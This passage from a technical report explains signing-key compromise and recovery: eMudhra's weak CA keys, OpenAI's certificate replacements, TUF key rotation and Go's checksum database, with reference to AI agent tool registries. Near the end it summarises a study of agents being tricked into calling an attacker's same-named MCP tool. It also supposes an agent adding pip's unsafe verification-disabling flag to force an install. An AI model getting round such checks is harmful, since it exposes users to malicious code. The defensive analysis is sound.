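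The module then held two objects under the same label for each authority. The original keys were sound, but eMudhra used the re-imported ones, which contained different data, for the certificates. It also sent the matching requests to Sectigo for cross-signing. The participants had not realised the two objects differed.

These explanations cover why the wrong key was chosen, but not how a 384-bit number became a single byte. By 1 November, when Hochstein wrote, eMudhra had hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. Hochstein noted that a security requirement and a test had both contributed to the failure. A simple safeguard would have been to compare the public key in each certificate request with the one originally generated.

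### Hours for browsers

According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), its team for trusted CAs received the report at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October. The team pushed out a CRLSet that evening. The update blocked the public keys instead of individual certificates, so it also covered Sectigo's cross-signed versions. Users did not have to update or restart Chrome.

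Mozilla got the report at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, less than three hours later. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* announced the block on 20 October. Apple had blocked the certificates on its devices on the 19th, and Microsoft followed on the 20th. eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours of learning about the problem.

The push systems did not reach every browser. Kumar (2026) reports in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* that Mozilla also released new versions of Firefox for people whose settings prevented OneCRL updates. Still, most people who browse the web were protected within three days of the report, usually before they could have heard of eMudhra.

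### Software updates for everything else

Helme lists many other programs that, by default, check neither revocation nor Certificate Transparency, including curl (a command-line download tool), git, Python, Node.js, Go, Java and package managers. These programs rely on a list of trusted roots stored on disk or built into the program, so eMudhra and Sectigo could not protect them by revoking the intermediates.

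Jackson's announcement gave maintainers of such software three options. If their clients reliably checked revocation and refused to connect when a check got no answer, the maintainers could change nothing. If they had a way to block particular intermediates, they should use it at once. Otherwise, they should consider removing the roots above those intermediates. Mozilla removed eMudhra's root from the list it maintains for other software, although this would cut off some legitimate servers until they switched to certificates from another authority.

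The table shows how the fix reached different clients. The two middle columns describe default settings.

| Client | Uses revocation data | Requires log timestamps | How the fix arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes, CRLSets | Yes | Background update, 17 October |
| Firefox | Yes, OneCRL and CRLite | Yes | Background update, 17 October |
| Safari | Yes, from Apple | Yes | Apple's block, 19 October |
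| Go programs | No | No | Go 1.27.3 or 1.26.10 |
| Python programs using certifi | No | No | certifi 2026.10.19 |
| uv | No | No | uv 0.13.4 |
| Node.js | No | No | Still pending on 20 October |
| curl built into macOS | No | No | macOS update, 9 November |

Certifi is a Python package that contains a list of trusted roots, and uv installs and runs Python software. The maintainers of Electron, a framework for building desktop applications, also had to issue new releases, one for each of its three supported versions.

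Agents depend heavily on these programs. Users commonly start a local MCP server with npx, which runs on Node.js, or with uvx, which is part of uv. Visual Studio Code, a code editor with a built-in agent, is an Electron application. An agent may therefore connect to a tool server through software that lacks the protections of the user's browser.

Suppose Alice runs her weather server remotely at example.com, and a user's agent connects to it from a Node.js program over a hotel's network. An attacker who controls that network and has forged a certificate for example.com could pose as Alice's server, read the user's access token and send back altered tool descriptions, without stealing anything from Alice. A locally installed package is safer if the client already knows the package's expected hash, because a forged certificate cannot make a different file match it.

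Protection varied between programs on the same Mac. Apple's block covered Safari from 19 October, but the built-in curl read its trusted roots from a separate file and ignored revocation. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) reports that Apple fixed curl, git and other command-line tools on 9 November. In the meantime, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* offered a command that deleted both affected roots from the file. It also provided test addresses for each chain of signatures, so users could check whether their software still accepted that chain.

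A published fix still has to reach the programs people run. Go compiles its libraries into each program, so installing a new version of Go does not repair programs built with the old one. A container, a packaged copy of a program with its supporting files, may also have its own list of roots, which stays the same until someone rebuilds the container. Brian Fox, a co-founder of the software security firm Sonatype, told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of these lists. He expected forgotten containers, embedded devices and old vendor tools to remain exposed longest.

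### Would the logs have exposed a forgery?

Anyone who looked at the certificates after April 2025 could have recovered the keys, and nobody can tell who did. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reported no sign of misuse as of 21 October and noted that the major browsers had a safeguard, Certificate Transparency, that would have exposed any attempt against their users. Google had searched the transparency logs and found no website certificates from the six relevant intermediates before its block.

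The empty search makes an attack on ordinary users of up-to-date Chrome very unlikely over the whole period of about 17 months. Chrome requires timestamps, so an attacker could have avoided leaving a public record only if log operators had broken their promises to publish.

The logs might not have stopped an attack. An attacker willing to be found out could have logged a forged certificate and used it against Chrome users until someone noticed. Cloudflare's experience with 1.1.1.1 suggests that even a well-equipped victim could have taken a long time to notice.

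The empty log search is almost no evidence that curl, Node.js and the other clients were not attacked. They would have accepted a forged certificate without log timestamps, so an attacker who targeted a build server or an agent had no reason to log it. The only traces would have been on the victim's machine or in recordings of its network traffic. eMudhra's chairman said there had been no compromises or data breaches, but the company could not have seen such an attack either, because a forger with the key does not need to contact the CA.

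Google's search also does not cover the two code-signing keys. Browsers require logging only for website certificates, so a forged code-signing certificate would not have had to appear in any log. CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, warned that attackers could use these keys to make malicious software look as if a trusted publisher had signed it.

Runtimes such as Node.js could in principle require timestamps, but they would then need a current list of approved logs, as Chrome does. A list frozen into a container would go out of date, and the program would eventually have to reject legitimate sites or fail open. Operators would need to supply these programs with regular updates to their security data, which could also include a list of blocked intermediate certificates.

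### A second batch and a cut-off date

On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. Greig reports that the business brought in 1% of eMudhra's revenue. The company promised to keep its revocation services running until all the certificates it had issued had expired or customers had replaced them.

eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates on 7 November and filed an incident report on them three days later. These used RSA, an older type of key, and nobody had shown that the keys were weak. The reason, according to Krčmář, in *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, was that the company could not document that it had handled the private keys safely.

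Google was not satisfied either. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, the Chrome Root Program explained that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome had already decided to remove the root above the original eight, and it now set a cut-off for eMudhra's other root, G1. Certificates under G1 would keep working only if their earliest log timestamp was 16 November or earlier, so existing customers could stay online while they moved to another CA.

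The cut-off depends on the logs because the CA itself writes the issue date in a certificate. Anyone who had obtained one of its keys could backdate a new certificate to early November, but could not get an honest log to backdate the timestamp. Clients that ignore log timestamps must either rely on the issue date or remove the root and break the sites that still use it.

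## OpenAI's two signing-certificate replacements in 2026

When a software publisher's signing key may have leaked, revoking it can disable the publisher's genuine software along with any forgeries. OpenAI faced this problem twice in the spring of 2026 with the keys that sign its desktop apps, which include ChatGPT, the web browser Atlas and the coding agent Codex.

Before distributing a Mac app outside Apple's App Store, a developer normally has to sign it with a private key whose matching certificate comes from Apple, then send it to Apple for a malware check called notarisation. If the app passes, Apple issues a ticket for it. According to Apple's *Developer ID*, macOS uses the signature and the ticket to verify that an app is not known malware and that nobody has tampered with it. To pass off malware as an OpenAI app, an attacker therefore needs the signing key and, unless the victim overrides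 a warning, Apple's ticket.

### A malicious library in the signing workflow

On 31 March 2026, hackers hijacked a developer's account and published two infected versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), published by Axios, a news outlet unrelated to the library. One of OpenAI's automated jobs on GitHub Actions downloaded and ran an infected version that day. The job helped sign the company's macOS apps, so it had access to the signing certificate, its key and the notarisation credentials.

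OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, attributes the incident to the job's configuration. The job identified a piece of code by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by a hash that fixes the exact version. It also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes a package manager ignore new releases until others have had time to find problems in them.

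OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not copied the key, partly because of when the job ran the malicious code and when it loaded the certificate. It also found no sign of misuse. It still treated the key as stolen, replaced it and announced that it would revoke the old certificate on 8 May.

### The replacement is exposed too

Five days after that deadline, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed a second incident. Malicious versions of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript packages, had infected two employees' computers. The attackers copied a limited set of credentials from source code repositories those employees could access. The repositories contained signing certificates, and OpenAI listed its keys for macOS, iOS, Windows and Android as affected. It replaced all of these keys and planned to revoke the macOS certificate on 12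 June, but did not say whether the attackers had copied the keys.

The macOS key exposed in May was almost certainly the replacement made in April. OpenAI did not state this outright, but the version numbers in its two announcements point to it:

| Product | First release signed with April's new certificate | Last release signed with the certificate replaced in May |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Desktop | 1.2026.051 | 1.2026.118 |
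| Codex app | 26.406.40811 | 26.506.31421 |
| Codex CLI | 0.119.0 | 0.130.0 |
| Atlas | 1.2026.84.2 | 1.2026.119.1 |

All the releases in the last column are newer than those in the middle column. OpenAI signed both sets with the same certificate, unless it changed certificates again in between.

After April, OpenAI began introducing stronger protections in phases, including a minimum release age for packages. The two infected computers did not yet have the settings that would have blocked the malicious download. OpenAI had fixed the workflow that exposed the first key, but it kept signing material in repositories that an infected laptop could reach, so a new key could still be exposed.

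### Closing down the old certificate in stages

OpenAI responded in much the same way both times:

1. It worked with Apple to stop new notarisations under the old certificate. A thief could still sign an app but could no longer get a ticket for it, so macOS would block the app by default.
2. It obtained a new certificate with a new key.
3. It signed new versions of its apps with that key and asked users to update.
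4. It reviewed past notarisations for any it did not recognise, since the block in the first step could not undo a ticket that a thief already had. It found none.
5. It set a date for revoking the old certificate.

Some of the first four steps can overlap, but revocation has to come last. If OpenAI had revoked first, users would have lost their apps before replacements were available.

The review in step 4 partly substitutes for a transparency log. Every app has to go through Apple to get a ticket, so OpenAI could compare Apple's records with its intended releases. Outsiders cannot repeat this comparison because the records are not public. The review also could not detect malware that a thief signed but never sent to Apple.

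### The cost of waiting and the cost of revoking

The first revocation came 28 days after OpenAI's announcement and 38 days after the infected job ran. In May, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice. It waited so that the apps could update themselves first. An app that macOS refuses to open can't run its own updater. According to Apple, users can no longer install software signed with a revoked certificate or open copies already on a Mac. The Eclectic Light Company's *How does your Mac know when Apple revokes a developer certificate?* (2020) reports that Apple once revoked developer Charlie Monroe's certificates by mistake, and Macs connected to the internet could no longer run the software signed with them.

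Despite four weeks' notice, some users had not updated their apps when OpenAI revoked the first certificate. OpenAI had sent notifications through its apps, according to AppleInsider. heise online's *Alleged malware* reports that after the revocation, macOS displayed warnings that old versions of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas contained malware, and moved them to the trash. Some users saw the warning immediately after a restart, without opening the app. One Atlas user, Matiello11 (2026), wrote in *macos deleted my chatgpt Atlas* that macOS also blocked a new installer downloaded from OpenAI's website. That is a single report, and the cause is unclear. False malware warnings may teach users to distrust genuine ones or look for ways around them.

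Waiting to revoke the old certificate was risky because anyone who had stolen its key could keep signing apps as OpenAI until the deadline. macOS would block an app without a notarization ticket, but users can override the block, and a fake download page could include instructions for doing so. The replacement also affected companies that allow only approved apps. OpenAI told them that the certificate's fingerprint had changed but its Team ID, the identifier Apple gives each developer, had not. A company that approved apps by Team ID could accept the new versions without changing anything, but its list would also allow malware signed with the old key. Approving apps by fingerprint let a company tell the two apart, but required it to update its list.

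On balance, waiting to revoke was reasonable in April. The key had probably not leaked, Apple could refuse tickets for new forgeries, and OpenAI promised to revoke sooner if it saw signs of misuse. Waiting was harder to defend in May, when attackers had definitely taken some credentials from the repositories that held the keys. In both cases, OpenAI's delay relied on Apple's ticket check as a second safeguard. If a tool registry accepts any release with a valid signature without a second check, a thief could publish forged releases throughout a month's delay.

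### From what date is a stolen key invalid?

This dilemma arises largely because revocation on macOS covers everything a certificate has ever signed. If a thief copies the key, signatures made before the theft are still genuine, and ideally clients would reject only the later ones. But clients can't rely on the signer's date to tell them apart, because a thief can backdate a signature, just as anyone with one of eMudhra's keys could have backdated a certificate.

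An independent clock solves this, and *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specified a standard way to provide one. The publisher signs a release and sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the current time, signs the result with its own key and returns it as a token. A client can later check that the token matches the signature and that its time is before the key's revocation date. The thief can't get a token with an earlier time unless the authority is dishonest or has lost control of its own key. A transparency log can do the same job by recording when it added each entry.

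Suppose a thief copies Alice's key on 10 March, and Alice finds out and revokes it on 14 March. Someone has used the key to sign three releases of her weather server. Signature A is Alice's own, from 1 March. The thief made signature B on 12 March and dated it honestly, then made signature C on 16 March and dated it 2 March. Each went into a log on the day it was made. The last three columns show what a client would do under different rules:

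| Signature | Date written by signer | Log's entry time | Signer's date, cut-off 10 March | Log time, cut-off 10 March | Log time, cut-off 14 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Alice) | 1 March | 1 March | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| B (thief) | 12 March | 12 March | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| C (thief) | 2 March | 16 March | Accept | Reject | Reject |

A client that relies on the signer's date accepts the backdated forgery, C. A client that uses the log's time rejects C, but the cut-off also has to be the date of the theft. If Alice uses the date she discovered the theft, the client accepts B.

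The rule works only if clients reject any signature from a revoked key that has no independent record of when it was made. Otherwise the thief would just not log the forgeries. Alice therefore has to log or timestamp every release when she makes it. If she logs a genuine release only after the cut-off, clients can't tell it from a forgery.

Clients also have to trust whoever supplies the timestamps. A log with witnesses offers some protection against false ones. If witnesses countersigned a checkpoint of 5,000 entries on 10 March, a dishonest operator cannot pass off entry 5,200 as older than that checkpoint. An ordinary timestamping authority has no comparable record of the order in which it issued its tokens.

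macOS already has the timestamps that such a rule needs. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is that signing certificate still valid?* (2026) explains that signed apps carry a trusted timestamp, which lets them keep running after their certificate expires. This protection ends if Apple revokes the certificate. If macOS had supported a cut-off of 31 March for OpenAI's first certificate, OpenAI could have revoked it on 10 April and left older apps working. Only releases signed between the infection and the switch to the new key would have stopped.

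OpenAI knew when the infected job ran, so it could have chosen that cut-off with some confidence. Publishers often don't know when a theft happened, and the safe cut-off is then the earliest date it could have happened. In April 2026, attackers tricked their way into a support system at the certificate authority DigiCert and obtained code-signing certificates meant for its customers. SecurityWeek reports that DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, 27 of which it had explicitly linked to the attacker. According to Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*, DigiCert set each certificate's revocation date to its date of issue. A timestamp can't keep a signature valid under that rule, so any customer who had signed genuine software with one of the 60 would have had to sign it again.

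### The rule in *Notarized Agents*

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposed using a log's clock for records of what AI agents do. In this design, called Sello, each service that an agent calls signs a receipt describing the call and publishes it, encrypted, in a transparency log. A separate table lists revoked keys, each with a time called revoked_at. The agent's owner rejects a receipt if both of these conditions hold:

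- the key that signed it is in the table of revoked keys
- the log's entry time for the receipt ≥ revoked_at

Receipts that entered the log earlier remain valid, whatever date the service wrote in them. Figuera acknowledges that the rule does not catch forgeries logged after the theft but before revoked_at, such as signature B. Setting revoked_at back to the time of the theft would catch them, but would also reject any genuine receipts from the same period. Owners may also keep using a saved copy of the key registry for up to 24 hours, so a revocation can take a day to reach them.

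Figuera presents the use of log time as new, and "to our knowledge, not present in current transparency-log deployments". The underlying idea dates back to at least 2001, when Adams and colleagues gave the example of using a timestamp to show that someone made a signature before the certificate was revoked. Pinkas (2003) stated in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* that the timestamp must come before the revocation date. The same wording appears in a policy document that Debian distributes with the timestamping software of Sigstore, a signing service for open-source projects.

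Browsers had also set cut-offs by log timestamp before Figuera wrote, as Chrome later did for eMudhra. Google (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a certificate authority, after 11 November 2024. DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, lists the cut-offs that Chrome, Apple and Mozilla set, all based on the date of a certificate's log timestamp. These cut-offs differ from Figuera's rule in two ways. The browsers were phasing out an authority they no longer trusted rather than responding to a stolen key, and they used the time when a log promised to add a certificate rather than the time when it was added. But they relied on the log's date instead of the signer's, so the rule is mostly not new for transparency logs in general. Applying it to receipts for agents' actions may still be new, although Figuera reports that no service had adopted the design.

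## The Update Framework: rules for surviving stolen signing keys

OpenAI could replace its Mac signing key because Apple, which Macs already trust, issued a certificate for the new one. A registry that signs its own list of releases has no such authority above it. If its key is stolen, it has to announce a new one over a connection an attacker may control, and the stolen key may be all it has to sign the announcement with.

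Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, found that the update systems of the time had little or no defence against stolen signing keys. They describe break-ins at two Linux distributors in August 2008. Fedora feared that an intruder had obtained its package-signing key and sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the suspect one. At Red Hat, an intruder managed to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key had not leaked but had no secure way to make clients stop trusting the malicious packages.

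The Update Framework (TUF) is a set of rules and file formats that any update system can adopt. Its designers assumed that attackers would steal at least one of a project's keys and could also answer clients' requests, for instance by running a mirror (a server with a copy of the registry's files). TUF is meant to limit the harm one stolen key can do and make that key easy to replace.

### Four roles

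TUF divides a registry's authority among four roles: root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file, which has a version number and an expiry date. Under the specification published by The Update Framework, client software comes with a trusted copy of the root file. To look for a new release, the client then works through the roles in order:

1. It fetches any newer root files, which list the valid keys for all four roles.
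2. It fetches the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot file.
3. It fetches the snapshot file, which gives the current version number of every targets file.
4. It fetches the targets file, which gives the size and hash of each release.
5. It downloads the release and compares it with that hash.

A role can also have a threshold, the number of its keys that must sign. If a role has five keys and a threshold of three, a thief with two of them cannot sign anything clients will accept.

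The last column of this table applies to a thief who has enough keys to sign for one role and also controls the client's connection.

| Role | Where the registry keeps the keys | What the thief can do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Offline | Anything, by naming new keys for the other roles |
| Targets | Offline | Nothing at once |
| Snapshot | Offline if possible, but often online | Nothing at once |
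| Timestamp | Online | Hide new releases for a limited time |

The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it to sign a fresh file every day or so. That makes it the easiest key to steal, so the designers gave it the least power. The root keys can stay in a safe, since their owners may need them only once a year.

Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles and think a single key is usually enough for the other two. They warn that a small organisation may store all its keys in one place, which protects it no better than a single key. They also advise generating the keys with different software. A threshold gives no protection if one faulty procedure produced all the keys, and eMudhra's eight weak keys show that this can happen.

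### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

An attacker can do harm without forging a release. In a rollback attack, the attacker gives the client an old release instead of a newer one, such as Alice's vulnerable version 1.1 instead of 1.2. TUF clients record the version numbers of the files they have accepted and reject lower ones. The snapshot file covers the whole registry, so this check protects even tools the client has never installed. A newly installed client has no such record and depends on expiry dates to reject old files.

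In a fast-forward attack, a thief exploits this defence by signing files with enormous version numbers, so that genuine files look old. To recover, the registry replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys. Clients that see the change delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files and accept the registry's normal numbering again.

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the client old files so that it never learns of an update. Expiry dates limit how long this can go unnoticed. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013), a plan for using TUF at PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, recommends that timestamp and snapshot files expire after one day, and root and top-level targets files after one year. A thief with the timestamp key can keep signing new timestamps for an old snapshot, but only until the snapshot expires. The client can then tell that something is wrong, though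 it still can't get the update if the attacker blocks its connection. An attacker who can also set back the client's clock may defeat this check.

A mix-and-match attack combines files that never existed together in the registry. Suppose Alice's weather server depends on a library for reading forecasts. An attacker with the timestamp and snapshot keys could pair her latest release with a genuine but old and vulnerable version of the library. The rollback check restricts the attacker to files at least as new as those the client has already seen.

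A thief without the root keys needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together to make clients install malware. But many registries sign snapshots and timestamps automatically whenever somebody uploads a release, so a thief who can upload a forged targets file gets the other two signatures from the registry. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key.

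A second gap exists if the snapshot file lists only version numbers, which the specification allows to save space. A thief who has the targets key and controls a client's connection could then substitute a forged targets file with the expected version number. Including hashes in the snapshot file closes this gap.

### Replacing a stolen root key

Suppose a registry has five root keys, held by different people, and requires three signatures. A thief steals key E while root version 7 is current. The registry publishes version 8, which lists a new key, H, in its place. It had already replaced two other keys in versions 6 and 7, when their holders left:

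| Root version | Keys listed | Change | Signatures on the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | | |
| 6 | B, C, D, E, F | F replaces A | B, C, D |
| 7 | C, D, E, F, G | G replaces B | C, D, F |
| 8 | C, D, F, G, H | H replaces the stolen E | D, F, G |

Each new root file must have enough valid signatures to meet both the previous file's threshold and its own. Version 8 therefore needs three signatures from the keys listed in version 7 and three from the keys listed in version 8. Keys D, F and G are in both lists, so their three signatures meet both thresholds. If the registry had replaced all five keys at once, it would have needed six signatures, three from the old keys and three from the new.

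Now a laptop that last updated at version 5 comes back online. It can't go straight to version 8, because it recognises only one of the three signatures, D's. It moves forward one version at a time:

1. It downloads version 6 and finds the signatures of B, C and D, which are in both version 5 and version 6. It saves version 6 as its trusted root file.
2. It downloads version 7 and checks C, D and F against versions 6 and 7.
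3. It downloads version 8 and checks D, F and G against versions 7 and 8. From then on it ignores E.
4. It asks for version 9, finds none, and checks that version 8 has not expired.

The client ignores the expiry dates of versions 6 and 7, since it only passes through them. The registry must therefore keep every old root file available indefinitely.

Retired keys remain dangerous to clients that are far behind on updates. Someone with A, B and E could have signed a false version 6, and the laptop would have accepted it because version 5 lists all three keys. The thief already has E, so the former holders of A and B should have destroyed their keys when they left.

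An attacker who controls a client's connection can also withhold version 8. The client then keeps treating E as a root key until version 7 expires, but the thief still needs two more keys to use E.

### Losing three of the five

A thief who has three root keys can sign a false version 8 of the root file that lists only the thief's own keys. A client that accepts it will reject the registry's genuine version 9, which lacks the thief's signatures. The registry then has to deliver a new root file another way, such as in a new installer for the client. Even that may not be enough, because the thief could already have installed malware. The specification advises assuming that this has happened and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

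Three keys can also be lost without a theft, for example if their holders forget the passwords. The remaining two cannot sign a new root file, so clients stop updating when the current file expires, and everyone needs a new installer. A registry that raises its threshold makes this failure more likely. If it required four signatures out of five, losing two keys would be enough to cause it.

### Replacing a publisher's key

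So far the registry has signed the list of releases, but TUF also lets it delegate a namespace to its publisher. The registry's targets file lists Alice's public key, the number of signatures required and a path pattern such as io.github.alice/\*. Clients accept her key only for files under that path. The registry can also mark the delegation as terminating, so that if Alice's own targets file doesn't list a release, clients stop looking rather than accept it from a publisher further down the list of delegations.

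Suppose version 17 of Alice's targets file lists releases 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 of her weather server. A thief gets her signing key, P1, and her upload token, and publishes version 18, which adds a malicious release 1.3. The recovery goes like this:

1. Alice convinces the registry of her identity and gives it a new public key, P2.
2. The registry signs a new version of its own targets file, in which P2 replaces P1.
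3. Alice signs version 19 of her targets file with P2. It lists 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 with the hashes from version 17, leaves out 1.3 and adds a clean release, 1.4.
4. The registry signs a new snapshot file and a new timestamp file.

All of Alice's genuine releases need a signature from P2, including those from before the theft. *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up plan to give PyPI's developers their own keys, suggests that developers repackage and re-sign everything. But in TUF the signature covers the list of hashes, not each package, so Alice can restore her old releases with one signature if she has a trustworthy record of their hashes. She adds 1.4 because many updaters only move to higher version numbers and would otherwise leave 1.3 in place.

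This avoids the problem of dates that OpenAI faced, because clients no longer accept any of P1's signatures and so don't have to work out which came before the theft. Alice vouches again for the releases she recognises, and the others disappear from the list. Clients learn of the change the next time they check for updates. An attacker who controls a client's connection but not the timestamp key can hide the change only until the timestamp file expires. TUF doesn't stop a malicious copy that is already running.

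The first step is the weak point, because a thief who has hijacked Alice's account can also ask for a new key. Samuel and colleagues suggested that PyPI might need extra checks that such requests did not come from someone with stolen login details, but left the specifics to PyPI. The registry's own keys matter too, because the registry can reassign any namespace. *PEP 480* would therefore protect established projects' delegations with an offline key, which an intruder on PyPI's servers could not use. However, an administrator would have to fetch that key before Alice could recover.

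Delegation would let tool registries firmly link a publisher to the files under its name, but agents can also confuse publishers while they are running. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) tested five language models connected to a legitimate MCP server and an attacker's server. The attack worked best when the attacker's tool had the same name as the genuine one, a description suited to the task and compatible inputs. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's tool, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked for clarification. A TUF delegation would not prevent this, because it covers files in a registry and not the tool names that a running server announces. The agent application would also have to link each running server to a verified publisher.

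### Thirteen years of plans at PyPI

TUF is easiest to deploy when one organisation distributes a few files that seldom change. Sigstore uses it to tell clients which certificates and log keys to trust. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, specifies it for releases of its Morphir software. The official Morphir repository requires at least two root signatures, but its first version has no separate keys for individual publishers.

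The Update Framework is much harder to apply to a public registry. In their 2010 prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own delegated role. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, and changed with every upload. By November 2019, PyPI had about 2.3 million files. *PEP 458* would divide them among 16,384 small lists, so that each client downloads only the lists it needs. It estimates that this would add 5–9% to a typical download for returning users and 69% for first-time users.

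Developers also expect a release to be available as soon as they upload it, so PyPI would have to sign it automatically. *PEP 458* therefore puts the keys for release lists, snapshots and timestamps online, and allows one key to be used for all three. This protects users from a malicious mirror, but an intruder on PyPI's own servers could sign malware. PyPI could recover afterwards using its offline root keys. *PEP 480* would prevent such forgeries for established projects whose developers sign their own releases.

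Both plans have moved slowly. *PEP 458* dates from 2013 and remained a draft until 2019, when the Python community put it on hold for lack of money. A participant in the *PEP 458* discussion recalled that Facebook had given $100,000 for security work on PyPI, which made the plan look feasible again. The community had approved it by mid-2020. *Roadmap for PEP 458* (di, 2022) is a public task list started in February 2022, and PyPI's developers had completed 38 of its 52 tasks by May 2025. *It's happening* (EuroPython, 2024), a talk announcement, acknowledged that the plan was still not in production after a decade. In August 2026, *PEP 458*'s status was still "Accepted", not "Final", and *PEP 480* was still a draft.

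Besides the problem of money, the changes to PyPI's code were so extensive that its maintainers would have struggled to review and maintain them, and the implementers switched to building a separate service. Some people also doubted that the benefits justified the work. One member of Python's security response team argued in the *PEP 458* discussion that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way that TUF would detect, while people were uploading malicious packages every day through the normal process, and TUF would have signed those like any others. This is a fair argument against making *PEP 458* a priority for PyPI, but the absence of a known break-in is little evidence of how well PyPI would recover from one.

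*PEP 480* also depends on developers taking part. Its designers expected that hardly any developers would sign their files if they had to manage keys by hand, so they proposed tools to automate this. Partial adoption would still leave users exposed. A participant in the 2014 mailing-list debate *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI* pointed out that if a user installs 100 files and 99 are signed, an intruder at PyPI can attack through the remaining one. An agent that loads many tools is exposed in the same way.

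### Docker switches off its checks

Docker, which runs the major container registry Docker Hub, put TUF into production in 2015 with Docker Content Trust, an optional check on who had published a container image and whether anyone had altered it. According to Docker, fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub use it, and nobody maintains the underlying software any more. Docker scheduled the final shutdown for 8 December 2026. Microsoft plans to remove support from the container registry on Azure, its cloud platform, in March 2028.

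The system also failed at key replacement, which TUF was supposed to make easy. Docker (2025) explained that its client software saved signing certificates and never refreshed them, "making certificate rotation impractical". The oldest certificates for its official images began to expire on 8 August 2025, and downloads of those images would start to fail, but only for users who had turned the check on. Docker's workaround for them was to turn it off.

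TUF clients are supposed to refuse updates when files expire, which makes freeze attacks visible. But if a registry lets its own files expire by mistake, clients also refuse good releases, and users learn to disable the check. *PEP 458* suggests an override for this case in pip, Python's package installer, with the deliberately alarming name `--unsafely-disable-package-verification`. An agent that can run commands might well add that option itself to make an installation work, so a tool registry would need to prevent agents from using the override.

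Docker now recommends newer signing tools, including Sigstore's, which store signatures alongside the image. It also suggests requesting images by their hash, which guarantees the exact contents but doesn't show whether the publisher has since withdrawn them.

### Who notices the theft?

The worked examples all begin after someone has discovered the theft. Samuel and colleagues say their work is "not concerned with detecting key compromise". They also assume that a project's internal processes are secure, which excludes a hijacked build pipeline. If a thief publishes release 1.3 with Alice's key and upload token, TUF delivers it to every client as a valid release until she reports it.

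A publisher could watch her own targets file for versions she didn't sign. That would expose a thief who publishes openly, but not an intruder who uses the registry's online keys to show different clients different files (a split view). TUF has no witnesses and gives clients no other way to compare what they have received.

TUF doesn't require a public history of releases either. *PEP 458* suggests deleting outdated snapshots after, say, an hour to save disk space. To help recover from a break-in, it recommends that PyPI keep private mirrors, or regularly post a hash of the current snapshot on Twitter so that someone with a saved copy could later prove it was genuine. Each post would work as a crude checkpoint, but no consistency proof would connect it to the next one.

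## Go's checksum database: a log run by the package registry

The Go programming language's package system keeps a public history of releases, unlike TUF. Since 2019, the standard Go client has checked public downloads against a transparency log by default, and publishers don't need a signing key.

Go calls a released unit of code a module and names it after its source location, such as github.com/alice/weather. According to *Life of a Go module*, Alice publishes version 1.2.0 by pushing a git tag, a label with that number, to her repository, without a separate upload. When someone requests the new version, Go's client, the `go` command, normally gets it through a mirror run by Google, which copies the code from GitHub on the first request.

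### The first download

Each Go project has a go.sum file that lists the hash of every module the project uses. If a later download of the same version has a different hash, the go command stops. But go.sum has no hash for a module that a developer is adding or upgrading, and the command used to accept whatever it received. An attacker who had broken into GitHub or was intercepting the connection only had to tamper with that first download.

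Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, suggested publishing a single go.sum for everyone in a transparency log called the Go checksum database. They defined a correct download as the same code that everyone else gets. Under this definition, nobody has to prove who wrote the code, so module authors don't need keys that could be stolen. Authors also can't change a version of their own module once the log has its hash.

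When a project needs a version that its go.sum doesn't list, the go command does the following:

1. It sends the module's name and version to the database. If the log has no entry for that version, the database fetches the code and adds one.
2. It receives the entry, which contains the hash, and a signed checkpoint.
3. It fetches the tiles it needs to build an inclusion proof, and verifies that the entry is in the log.
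4. It compares the checkpoint with the last one it saved, and verifies that the log has only grown.
5. It hashes the code it downloaded. If the result matches the entry, it adds the hash to go.sum. Otherwise it refuses the module.

The check fails closed, meaning that the download fails if the database can't supply a hash. An attacker therefore can't bypass the check by blocking the connection, as they could with OCSP. Companies have to list their private modules as exceptions. A developer who forgets to do this gets an error, but the go command has already sent the module's name to Google.

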